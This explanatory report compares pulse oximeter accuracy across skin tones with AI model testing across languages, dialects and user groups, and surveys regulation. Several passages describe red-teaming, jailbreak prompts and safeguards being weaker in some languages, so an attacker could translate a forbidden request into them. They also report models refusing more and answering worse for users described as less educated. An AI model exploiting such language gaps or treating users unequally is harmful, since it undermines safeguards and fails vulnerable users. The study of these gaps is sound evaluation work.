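Philips announced a new version of its reusable finger clip in July. According to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026), the company claims an Arms of 1.6% and a difference in accuracy of less than 0.5% between light and dark skin, at saturations of 85–100%. If the second figure refers to bias, it is well within the 1.5-point limit that FDA's draft sets for that range. Pennic gives no group comparison for saturations of 70–85%, where earlier studies found larger gaps.

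The FDA file that appears to match, republished as Innolitics' *Reusable Adult SpO2 Clip Sensor (3m) (M1196A)* (2026), records a clearance on 29 May. The predicate is a Philips sensor with a file number from 2006. Philips moved the light source and detector slightly, used a more matte and opaque material and adopted a calibration curve from other sensors. The new material may help, since FDA's 2024 paper cites evidence that the optical properties of a sensor's surface can affect accuracy. Philips also ran a new desaturation study with the expected FDA and ISO changes in mind. The public summary describes the test population as "large and diverse" but does not give the number of volunteers or any results by skin tone. The only accuracy result is an overall Arms of 3% or less, which is consistent with the company's figure of 1.6% but does not confirm it.

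On 8 June, Medtronic announced clearance of a Nellcor system with a new processor, Nell-EQ. The processor uses extra optical information about the patient and the sensor to calculate saturation, whereas an ordinary oximeter applies the same calibration curve to everyone. Medtronic reported earlier in the year that its three studies included 71 volunteers, of whom 32 had light skin, 19 medium and 20 dark on the Monk scale. Each band had at least a quarter of the volunteers, as FDA's draft recommends, but the total was less than half the recommended 150. Arms ranged from 1.33% to 1.69%.

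These are good results for overall accuracy, but they don't rule out a gap between skin tones. If the spread was 1.5 points in every band and the device was right on average for light and medium skin, an Arms of 1.69% would be compatible with readings that were, on average, almost 1.5 points too high on dark skin. Determining whether the gap was near that size would require the bias in each band.

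An FDA file for a Medtronic breathing monitor that contains the Nell-EQ processor comes closer to providing this. Innolitics' *Capnostream™35 Portable Respiratory Monitor (PM35MN)* (2026) reproduces the public summary of the monitor's clearance on 1 May. Medtronic tested people across the full Monk scale, also measured their ITA, and included the differences in bias in the device's labelling. The summary describes this testing and labelling but omits the numbers. The corresponding entry for the predicate is "not disclosed". FDA still found the two monitors substantially equivalent, so a buyer cannot tell from that finding whether an oximeter has published group results.

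Other clearances from 2026 show how much still depends on the manufacturer. In July, FDA (2026) cleared the LifeLens Physiological Monitor, a wearable patch, after an oxygen study with 29 participants of "diverse" skin tones. The public summary gives an accuracy of ±3.2% but no results by group. If that figure is an Arms, it meets the 2013 limit for reflectance sensors but would exceed the limit in the 2025 draft. In October, Masimo (2026) announced clearance of a system called smartSET, under a headline about outcomes for critical patients.

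## Tests of AI models across languages, dialects and kinds of user

Like pulse oximeters, AI models can score well overall while performing clearly worse for some groups. On knowledge questions, the gaps between languages have shrunk in recent models but have not closed. The evidence on safeguards and on users' dialect or background is more limited, and much of it comes from models that developers have since replaced.

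### What counts as a group

An oximeter takes one kind of measurement from one finger, so the groups that matter for its accuracy are mostly groups of people. A general-purpose model answers questions, writes software and carries out tasks for almost anyone. Its users differ in language, dialect, age, disability and state of mind. Its conditions of use also vary: it may run in a single exchange or a long conversation, with or without tools such as a web browser, and inside products that add their own instructions and filters.

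Of the differences that AI tests cover, only those between people, such as age and disability, are closely comparable to skin tone in oximeter tests. People cannot change these traits to get a better result, and they may never learn that others get one. Language is less comparable because a bilingual user can switch to English, though many users cannot. Conditions of use depend on the situation, so they are more like weak blood flow or the choice between a clip and an adhesive sensor on the same oximeter.

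Melanin directly affects the light that a pulse oximeter measures. A language model's answer depends on the user only through its input, which consists of the user's words, any images or sound, and whatever the product adds, such as an estimate of the user's age. Two people who send identical input will get equally accurate answers on average, although the same answer may suit one of them better. A tester can therefore keep a question constant and change only the dialect or one sentence about the user. Oximeter researchers could not run an equivalent test, because they could not change a volunteer's skin tone while keeping the finger otherwise the same.

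### Knowledge questions in 42 languages

Global MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages. Singh and colleagues built it in 2024 from MMLU, a widely used English test, and had people check the translations for some languages. In May 2026 the American company Anthropic published results by language in the system card for its Claude Opus 4.8 model, with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT for comparison. The card lists 12 languages as "low-resource", meaning that little text in them is available for training.

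| Model | English | Average of 42 languages | Low-resource average | Weakest language | Gap to English, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.8% | 86.1% | 79.2% | Igbo, 71.9% | 19.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.4% | 89.9% | 86.2% | Igbo, 81.3% | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9% | 90.4% | 87.4% | Igbo, 82.9% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 90.6% | 88.3% | Yoruba, 83.8% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 92.2% | 90.3% | Kyrgyz, 88.1% | 6.2 |

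The average for Opus 4.8 is only 2.5 points below its English score, but the gap is much larger in Igbo, a language with tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria. The model got 17.1% of the questions wrong in Igbo, 2.4 times its 7.1% error rate in English.

Guessing conceals part of the gap. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

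score = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

and a gap in scores is only three quarters of the gap in k. On this simple model, the 10-point gap in Igbo corresponds to about 13 points of knowledge.

Any single language also has little effect on the average, much as a small group of volunteers did on Arms. Each language has a weight of 1/42, so a further 10-point fall in Igbo would lower the average by 0.24 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, but in Kyrgyz it scored below both Opus 4.8 (88.9%) and GPT-5.4 (89.7%).

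Performance gaps between English and other languages have been narrowing for some time. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba with outside researchers and speakers of those languages, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a smaller gap to English than for earlier models. Global MMLU includes four of the five languages, and Opus 4.8 still scored between 3.6 points (Amharic) and 8.5 points (Yoruba) lower in them than in English.

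By September 2026 the average had risen further, to 94.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). That is higher than Opus 4.8 had scored in English alone. If Fable 5.1 scores about 95% in English, its average gap to the other languages is roughly one point. The card gives only the average, though, and a model that scored 94.3% in 41 languages and 81.7% in one would have the same average. Fable 5.1 therefore probably scores nearly as well in most of the languages as in English on this test, but the size of the worst gap is unknown.

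Some of the narrowing may come from the test. The English scores in the table are all between 91.8% and 94.3%, presumably because the models are near the top of what these questions can measure, whereas the Igbo and Yoruba scores had plenty of room to rise. Harder questions might widen the gap again. When Anthropic compiled the May table, it also excluded the few responses that its software could not parse. If these were more common in the lower-scoring languages, excluding them would inflate those languages' scores. FDA's 2025 draft includes safeguards against the same problem in oximeter studies.

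### Translated questions and local ones

Translating a test keeps the questions the same in every language, which is like comparing patients at the same SaO2. But it also keeps the content of American exams. Singh and colleagues found that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9% of those requiring geographic knowledge focus on North America or Europe. A high score in Yoruba is therefore good evidence that a model can answer American exam questions in Yoruba, but weaker evidence that it can answer the questions a Yoruba speaker would ask.

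INCLUDE, a benchmark of questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages, avoids this problem. Models score somewhat lower on it than on Global MMLU. Opus 4.8 got 87.6% on INCLUDE and 90.4% on Global MMLU, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.7% and 92.2%. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported 90.5% and 93.2%. These differences can't be attributed to translation, because the two benchmarks use different questions and the regional exams may be harder. INCLUDE's questions also differ between languages, so it is poor at measuring the gap between any two of them. Translated and local questions make up for each other's weaknesses, so a language coverage requirement would probably need both.

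These tests are also all multiple choice, a format that Anthropic notes may miss fluency, grammar and cultural awareness. For example, a model can pick the right option in Igbo and still write Igbo that a native speaker finds hard to follow.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models and develop testing methods, and an international network links them. The network's first joint test was a small pilot in November 2024, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes (Singapore AISI, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). According to Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the pilot used one Meta model and showed that multilingual testing was possible but that the institutes needed to agree on a method.

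In the second exercise, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages (*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The institutes translated the prompts using both people and software, and native speakers checked the results. A third model graded every answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and human annotators reviewed the grades and made the final decisions.

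On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model was which. Most languages, including well-resourced ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, scored slightly below English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15 points of it. Results were weakest on jailbreak prompts, where, for at least one model, only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable.

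A gap of 10 points over the full set is too large to blame on chance. If about 85% of answers are acceptable and each prompt counts as an independent trial, the margin of uncertainty around the difference between two languages is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 699) = 3.7 points

For a category with 100 prompts and 80% acceptable answers, the margin grows to 11 points, so smaller gaps within a category may not be meaningful. The institutes also based their results on one run per language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent.

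The choice of model could matter more than the language, as it did with oximeters in intensive-care units in England. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a category. One of them officially supported only English, so part of its shortfall was in languages its developer had never claimed to cover. English was not always the safest language, and on privacy prompts it scored below the best language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

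The Cantonese set had no jailbreak prompts, the category in which other languages did worst. That may explain why Cantonese departed from the general pattern, with the models as likely to give a worse answer in English as in Cantonese. A table that lists Cantonese as covered would not show the missing category, just as an oximeter study can list dark-skinned volunteers who contributed hardly any readings at low saturation.

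Both models date from 2024, and neither was among the most capable even then. Most of the published evidence on current models is pooled. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 reports that 99.53% of responses to harmful requests on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, were harmless, a figure that combines requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian.

A pooled score this high limits the failure rate that any one group can have. If each of the seven languages supplied the same number of prompts, the worst case is that every failure occurred in one language, which would then have a failure rate of 7 × 0.47%, or 3.3%. A 15-point gap among the seven would therefore be impossible on this test. The score sets no such limit for Igbo, Yoruba or Kiswahili, because the seven include none of the 12 low-resource languages in the Global MMLU table.

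### Graders that are weaker in some languages

An oximeter study compares each reading with a blood sample analysed by a laboratory instrument that works equally well for everyone. The answer key serves a similar purpose in a multiple-choice test, but safeguard tests have no such reference, so somebody has to judge whether each answer was harmful. Developers increasingly use another model as the judge, because people cannot read tens of thousands of answers in dozens of languages.

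Vij and colleagues measured how often their grading model disagreed with the human annotators. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement between the grading model and people |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

In Japanese, the difference between the grading model's judgments and people's was larger than the safeguard gap the exercise was meant to measure. The grading model's most common error was accepting an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the answer then gave the harmful content.

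Such errors can hide a gap between languages. Suppose that 90% of a model's English answers and 78% of its Japanese answers are acceptable. If the grader is accurate in English but accepts half of the unacceptable answers in Japanese, the measured rates will be 90% and 89%, and the 12-point gap will appear to be one point. The grader would disagree with people on only 11% of the Japanese answers, a lower rate than Vij and colleagues observed. The equivalent for oximeters would be checking them against a laboratory instrument that itself read high on blood from dark-skinned patients.

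Human judges are a better reference, though less reliable than a blood sample. Most languages had few annotators, and they sometimes changed their judgments when they saw the same prompt again. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages reflected real differences in the answers, and the rest came from the judging.

The correct grade for an answer sometimes depends on where the judge lives. The Canadian institute handled the Cantonese tests and assessed the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt asked for help that would have infringed the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem. That copyright had expired in Canada, so the prompt could not test whether a model would help with infringement there.

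The annotators also found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite. A test that counted only explicit refusals would therefore make a model look less safe in those languages than it is. Incoherent answers, which were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, can make a model's safeguards look better than they are, because such answers give little harmful help. The institutes introduced a "not applicable" label for these cases. Without it, evaluators could mistake poor language ability for good safeguards, and the apparent safety would fade as the model learned the language.

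### Testing by people who speak the language

Testers can ask native speakers to look for failures instead of using a fixed set of translated prompts. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, tried this in November and December 2024. More than 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in the answers of four models, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). They worked in English and eight Asian languages. IMDA organised the challenge partly because no single organisation can test across so many languages and cultures, as its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains.

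Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that 86.1% of the biased answers came after a single prompt. This suggests that ordinary users could get biased answers without trying to provoke them. The models tested included Claude 3.5 and a version of Llama 3.1.

The headline figure is harder to interpret because it is a share of incidents, not a rate. If participants made half of their attempts in regional languages, biased answers were about 2.3 times as frequent in those languages as in English, but if they made 70% of their attempts in regional languages, the rates were the same. The oximeter data on premature babies raised a similar problem.

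Open-ended testing by native speakers has no fixed set of questions, so it is hard to compare languages or repeat the test on a later model. It is more useful for finding failures that translated questions miss. Evaluators could then turn the results into prompts for a standard test.

### Dialect and stated background

Tests that change only the user's dialect or background are the closest parallel to testing pulse oximeters across skin tones. In the best-known example, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and asked them to judge the person who wrote each. In one part of the study, the two texts had the same meaning. The prompts never mentioned race.

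In a hypothetical criminal case, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the other speakers. In a murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. When Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, the newer models gave much more favourable answers. A test that named the group would therefore have missed most of the prejudice. The tasks were artificial, since courts do not sentence people based on a tweet, and they had no right answers. The difference between the dialects is still meaningful because dialect should not have affected the verdict.

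In *One Language, Many Gaps*, Lin and colleagues (2024) had speakers of African American English rewrite in their dialect more than 1,200 problems from seven existing reasoning and programming benchmarks. Almost all of the models tested did worse on the rewritten problems. Of the AI tests described here, this one is most like a desaturation study, because the correct answers are known, the task stays the same and only the dialect differs.

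In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before factual questions. Accuracy fell for users described as less educated or less fluent in English, and most for those described as both. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of the questions for less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Few people introduce themselves like this before asking a question, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect in ordinary use. However, some chatbots now store facts about their users and supply them to the model automatically, which makes the set-up more realistic than it was in 2024.

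In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui and colleagues (2025) compared seven regional dialects with standard German. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits. Naming the dialect produced stronger bias than writing in it, the reverse of the American finding. A test therefore needs to signal the group in more than one way.

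All of these experiments predate the models of late 2026. Newer models generally make fewer mistakes on reasoning problems, which leaves less room for a gap in accuracy. There is no similar reason to expect that prejudice in open-ended judgements has faded, and the contrast between hidden and open prejudice in the *Nature* study makes it risky to assume so.

### Age and state of mind

Developers test models separately for some groups of users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests for users under 18 in six areas: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, gore, and self-harm. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. OpenAI chose difficult cases based on real conversations, so the scores do not measure how often teenagers receive a bad answer.

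A permitted gap between groups' results does not work well for teenagers and adults. An oximeter should show the same number for a teenager and an adult with the same SaO2, but a model should sometimes answer them differently, so OpenAI grades the teenage conversations against stricter rules. A regulator could set a minimum score for each age group, but it should not aim for equal treatment.

OpenAI also ran these tests with its protections for under-18s switched on. In real use, those protections apply only to users who are known or predicted to be under 18, so the test results don't hold for teenagers whom the product misclassifies as adults. Oximeter studies had a related weakness when staff misjudged skin tone by eye.

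A user's state of mind is even harder to establish. OpenAI tests whether models can do this using conversations that reveal a risk of self-harm or violence only when read as a whole. Astra also improved on these tests. The people who wrote or selected the conversations decided what a person in danger sounds like, so the tests may not represent users who express distress differently.

### The product around the model

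Conditions of use can produce larger differences than language does. Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% on harmful requests on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic measured 94.67% for the same underlying model without a system prompt, through the programming interface that software companies use, which means the failure rate was 11 times as high. Anthropic used a deliberately strict grading standard and left out the additional monitoring it applies in practice, so neither figure is the rate the public experiences.

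The test condition also changed which model looked safer. Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses 96.34% of the time without the system prompt, which was better than Fable 5.1, and 98.54% of the time on claude.ai, which was worse than Fable 5.1. A rule that did not specify the condition would let a developer report whichever comparison it preferred.

Long conversations are another weak point. In single exchanges on child safety, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of harmful requests even without a system prompt. In longer conversations, it behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of cases, give or take 6 points. On claude.ai the figure was 100%, and the difference shows how much the system prompt contributed. The drop from 99.90% to 84% does not measure the effect of length alone, because the single exchanges and the conversations used different scenarios and grading.

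An older Claude model wrote the user's messages in those conversations, based on a persona and tactics described by Anthropic's policy experts. This makes it easy to run many conversations under the same conditions, much as an artificial pulse makes it easy to repeat oximeter tests. But a model playing a user may write more fluently and predictably than people do. A new set of tests on influence campaigns has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. The 160 results provide less information than results from 160 separate scenarios would, just as 20 readings from one finger provide less information than readings from 20 people.

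The security of an AI application can also depend on the language used. In January 2026, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data in IMDA's second challenge, described in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the applications were far more secure in English than in Southeast Asian languages, even though they had been trained for those languages, but it does not quantify the difference. If the finding holds more widely, testing the underlying model in many languages but the finished product only in English would miss the problem.

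## What AI evaluation rules and published model reports require by group

None of the main rules for frontier models in the European Union or the United States specifies a language or group of users that developers must include in testing. The rules that come closest apply to AI with a particular purpose, such as hiring or diagnosis, and even these set no limit on how much performance may differ between groups.

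Two of the texts are European. The EU AI Act is the Union's general law on AI, and developers can choose to sign the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Two are American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The last, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft guidance for medical devices that contain AI. The table compares them on the five parts of a coverage requirement.

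| Text and legal force | Groups or conditions | Number | How testers decide who belongs | Group results | Permitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | The people and setting the system is meant for | "Sufficiently representative" data | Not specified | In the instructions, "when appropriate" | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (binding) | None | None | Not specified | None | None |
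| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Expected context of use; no languages | Large enough samples, as an example of good practice | Not specified | None by user group | None; developers set their own risk criteria |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act (binding, New York from 2027) | None to be tested | None | Not specified | None | None |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices (advice) | Sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, site, equipment, conditions of use | "Reasonable numbers" | Terms such as "sex" may need a definition | Yes, with confidence intervals | None |

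### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

High-risk systems include AI for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, and AI in some products already covered by EU safety law. Article 10 requires their training and testing data to be "sufficiently representative". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system will be used on, and reflect the place and setting of use. Providers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 13 requires the instructions to give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

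This is much stronger than the 2013 oximeter guidance because it is law and mentions group results. But it lets the provider choose the numbers unless a technical standard sets them. A representative sample can also include too few people from a small group to compare groups well. If 2% of a system's users belong to some group, a representative test set of 1,000 people will have 20 of them. At 80% accuracy, the margin of uncertainty for that group is about 17 percentage points either way.

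Providers do not yet have to comply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed those duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amendment may make group testing easier once the duties take effect. To compare ethnic groups, testers need to know who belongs to each one, but European data protection law restricts the use of that information. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

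These duties fall on whoever provides the high-risk system. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model would have to show that its test data represent job applicants, but the model's developer would not have that duty just because it supplied the model.

### Frontier models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures. The article does not mention any groups. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models from before August 2025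 comply.

The Code of Practice supplies the detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show compliance another way, and signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code's legal position is therefore similar to that of FDA guidance, since both are backed by a binding duty and leave some freedom over how to meet it.

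The Code's provisions on evaluation name no languages, and user groups are mentioned only in passing. One method the Code suggests for gathering background information on a risk is to survey or interview people about the effects of models, including effects on "vulnerable groups". The Code also lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk. Neither provision requires a developer to test a model separately for any group.

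The rules on conditions of use are firmer. Signatories must test the model in a way that matches its expected context of use, for instance by giving it the same tools it will have in a product. The tests must also match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model.

The Code concentrates on severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which helps to explain why it leaves out languages. Evaluators testing for a dangerous capability want to find the most a model can do, so testing in English is often enough because models tend to be strongest in it. For safeguards, the language in which they are weakest matters most, because an attacker can translate a forbidden request into it. Signatories must make their safeguards robust against attempts to get round them, and must test those safeguards as broadly as their reliance on them requires. This arguably already requires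 safeguard tests in several languages, but the text is unclear enough that a developer that tested only in English could dispute it.

The Code is much stronger on statistics than the 2013 oximeter guidance. It requires evaluations to be rigorous and suggests ways to show this, including large enough samples, a check of statistical power, repeated runs under different conditions and a report of how often human graders agree, but these are examples rather than minimums. Signatories also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and none of those criteria has to address differences between groups.

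Before release, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office all the results relevant to understanding the risks, plus at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an evaluation covered ten languages, five samples would miss at least half of the languages, although the AI Office can ask for more samples. The public gets a summary at most, and the developer can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

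The Code also has a shortcut that resembles 510(k) clearance. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk;
- it knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

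The new model then needs no outside evaluation for that risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Commission published the chapter, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Similarly, old devices can serve as 510(k) predicates. If nobody tested the reference model's safeguards in Swahili, the comparison would not expose a weakness that both models share. The exemption matters less for frontier models, because a developer's newest flagship usually scores higher than its predecessor and so doesn't qualify.

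### State laws and federal bills in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. The law mentions language only in a list of basic facts for the release report. Developers must state which languages the model supports, but they don't have to report which ones they tested or how well the model did in them.

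New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, also addresses severe harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules that require developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Such rules make it easier to hold a developer to its own plan, but they don't add tests by group to a plan that has none.

Three federal bills would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

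| Bill | Who tests | What a model has to meet |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The features that Hashim and colleagues describe do not include coverage by language or user group. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government's standards could require it of every developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would depend more on the verification organisations, and two of them could reasonably choose different languages. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, by which time developers will have replaced today's models.

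None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft also includes a federal programme of voluntary model testing.

These are all proposals. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can check whether a developer's tests were sound, but it may or may not look at results by language, depending on its instructions.

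### FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

FDA published its draft on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, the same month as its draft on oximeters. The AI draft covers, for example, software that looks for disease in medical images. FDA warns in the draft that a pooled score can hide poor results in some groups.

FDA recommends separate analyses by sex, age, race, ethnicity, severity or type of disease, hospital and equipment. Where relevant, the manufacturer should also analyse results by conditions of use, including the skill of the person operating the device. The analysis should account for repeated measurements on the same patient, and every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. These results should appear in both the submission and the labelling. The agency suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

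FDA also warns about software that rejects poor images before analysing them. A device that rejects the difficult cases will look more accurate than one that attempts them all. Manufacturers should therefore report how many cases the software rejected and recalculate the result as if it had got those cases wrong. The same check would suit AI tests in which evaluators drop answers that their software cannot read.

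The draft is weakest on numbers. A manufacturer needs enough people in a group for a statistically sound result only if it makes a specific claim about that group. Otherwise it should try to include "reasonable numbers". Suppose it tests a diagnostic tool on 200 people with a disease, 30 of whom belong to group B. The tool finds 90% of the cases among the other 170 people and 80% in group B. The margin of uncertainty around that 10-point gap is

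1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 170 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30) = 15 points

so the gap could easily be chance, and a reviewer would have no permitted gap to compare it with anyway. A manufacturer without demographic data can also explain why they are missing and how it has controlled the resulting risk.

FDA's oximeter draft, by contrast, gives exact numbers for both group sizes and permitted gaps. The difference is understandable because oximeters all measure the same quantity, and researchers had spent decades documenting one particular cause of error. AI-enabled devices do hundreds of different jobs, and nobody knows in advance which groups a new one will serve badly. FDA could set precise limits for oximeters only after the harm was well known, so general guidance for new technology will probably always be vaguer.

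Like the oximeter guidance, the AI draft is advice. In it, FDA recommends training AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended population, but its officials sometimes describe such expectations in firmer terms. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device centre, said all AI algorithms "are required" to be trained on such data. Federal law separately requires sponsors of certain device studies to submit a plan for recruiting diverse participants.

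For fiscal year 2026, completion of FDA's AI draft depended on resources, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the draft is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, ahead of the oximeter guidance. FDA also plans draft advice on generative AI, which produces text or images.

In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices with generative AI. According to the law firm Covington (2026), FDA could expect more evidence for riskier devices, but the paper does not specify how much for each level of risk. Whatever FDA decides will bind or guide makers of medical products. It would probably not cover a general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms, much as FDA's rules for medical oximeters did not cover the wellness oximeters that people used during the pandemic.

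### What developers disclose

System cards show what developers report when no rule specifies which groups to cover. The previous section described cards from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google published its model card for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a safety report on its R1 model in September 2025, with a paper in *Nature*.

| Model | Groups or conditions | Separate results |
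|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 42 languages, exam questions | Yes, for individual languages |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 42 languages, exam questions; seven languages, harmful requests; with and without a system prompt | By system prompt, but not by language |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Users under 18, in six areas of risk | Yes, compared with the previous model |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Safety in several languages | One pooled change from the previous model |
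| DeepSeek R1, September 2025 | Safety in 50 languages | Yes |

A buyer could not use these results to compare the five models, because the developers chose different groups, tasks and grading methods, and some reported a level where others reported a change. Google's figure can show that safety across languages improved on average, but not which languages remain weak. Anthropic gave exam results for individual languages in May and only an average in September. The reason may be innocent, such as limited space in a very long document, but no rule required Anthropic to keep publishing results for each language.

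None of these results comes with a stated limit on the gap between groups. DeepSeek came closest by labelling a language "high-risk" for a model if the model's safety score in that language fell below 60 out of 100. This sets a minimum for each language but does not limit the difference between languages, so a model that scored 95 in English and 61 in Swahili would have no high-risk language. DeepSeek also chose the threshold itself, although it applied the same one to rival models.

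Developers report conditions of use more often in tests of dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers, three of them Chinese, against the testing conditions in the EU Code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records flexible limits on how much text the model could produce in cybersecurity tests. In some weapons tests, Anthropic reported results that counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Both conditions help evaluators find the model's upper limit, but they don't measure how well the model works for the group of users it serves worst.

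### Leaving coverage to developers or requiring it

Developers know who uses their models, in which languages and for what. They can also change a test within weeks when it stops being informative, while a legislature would take far longer. Global MMLU, for example, already barely separates the best models in English. A statutory list of languages would leave out most of the world's languages and give developers less reason to spend money on them. CSIS reports that the US federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI because it worries that overregulation would discourage development.

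Publishing safeguard results by language carries a risk with no close parallel in oximetry, because attackers could use the failure rates to choose which language to use. This is a good reason not to publish every result, but a weaker reason not to measure failure rates at all, since a developer can send the figures to a regulator in confidence. The EU Code already provides a channel for this.

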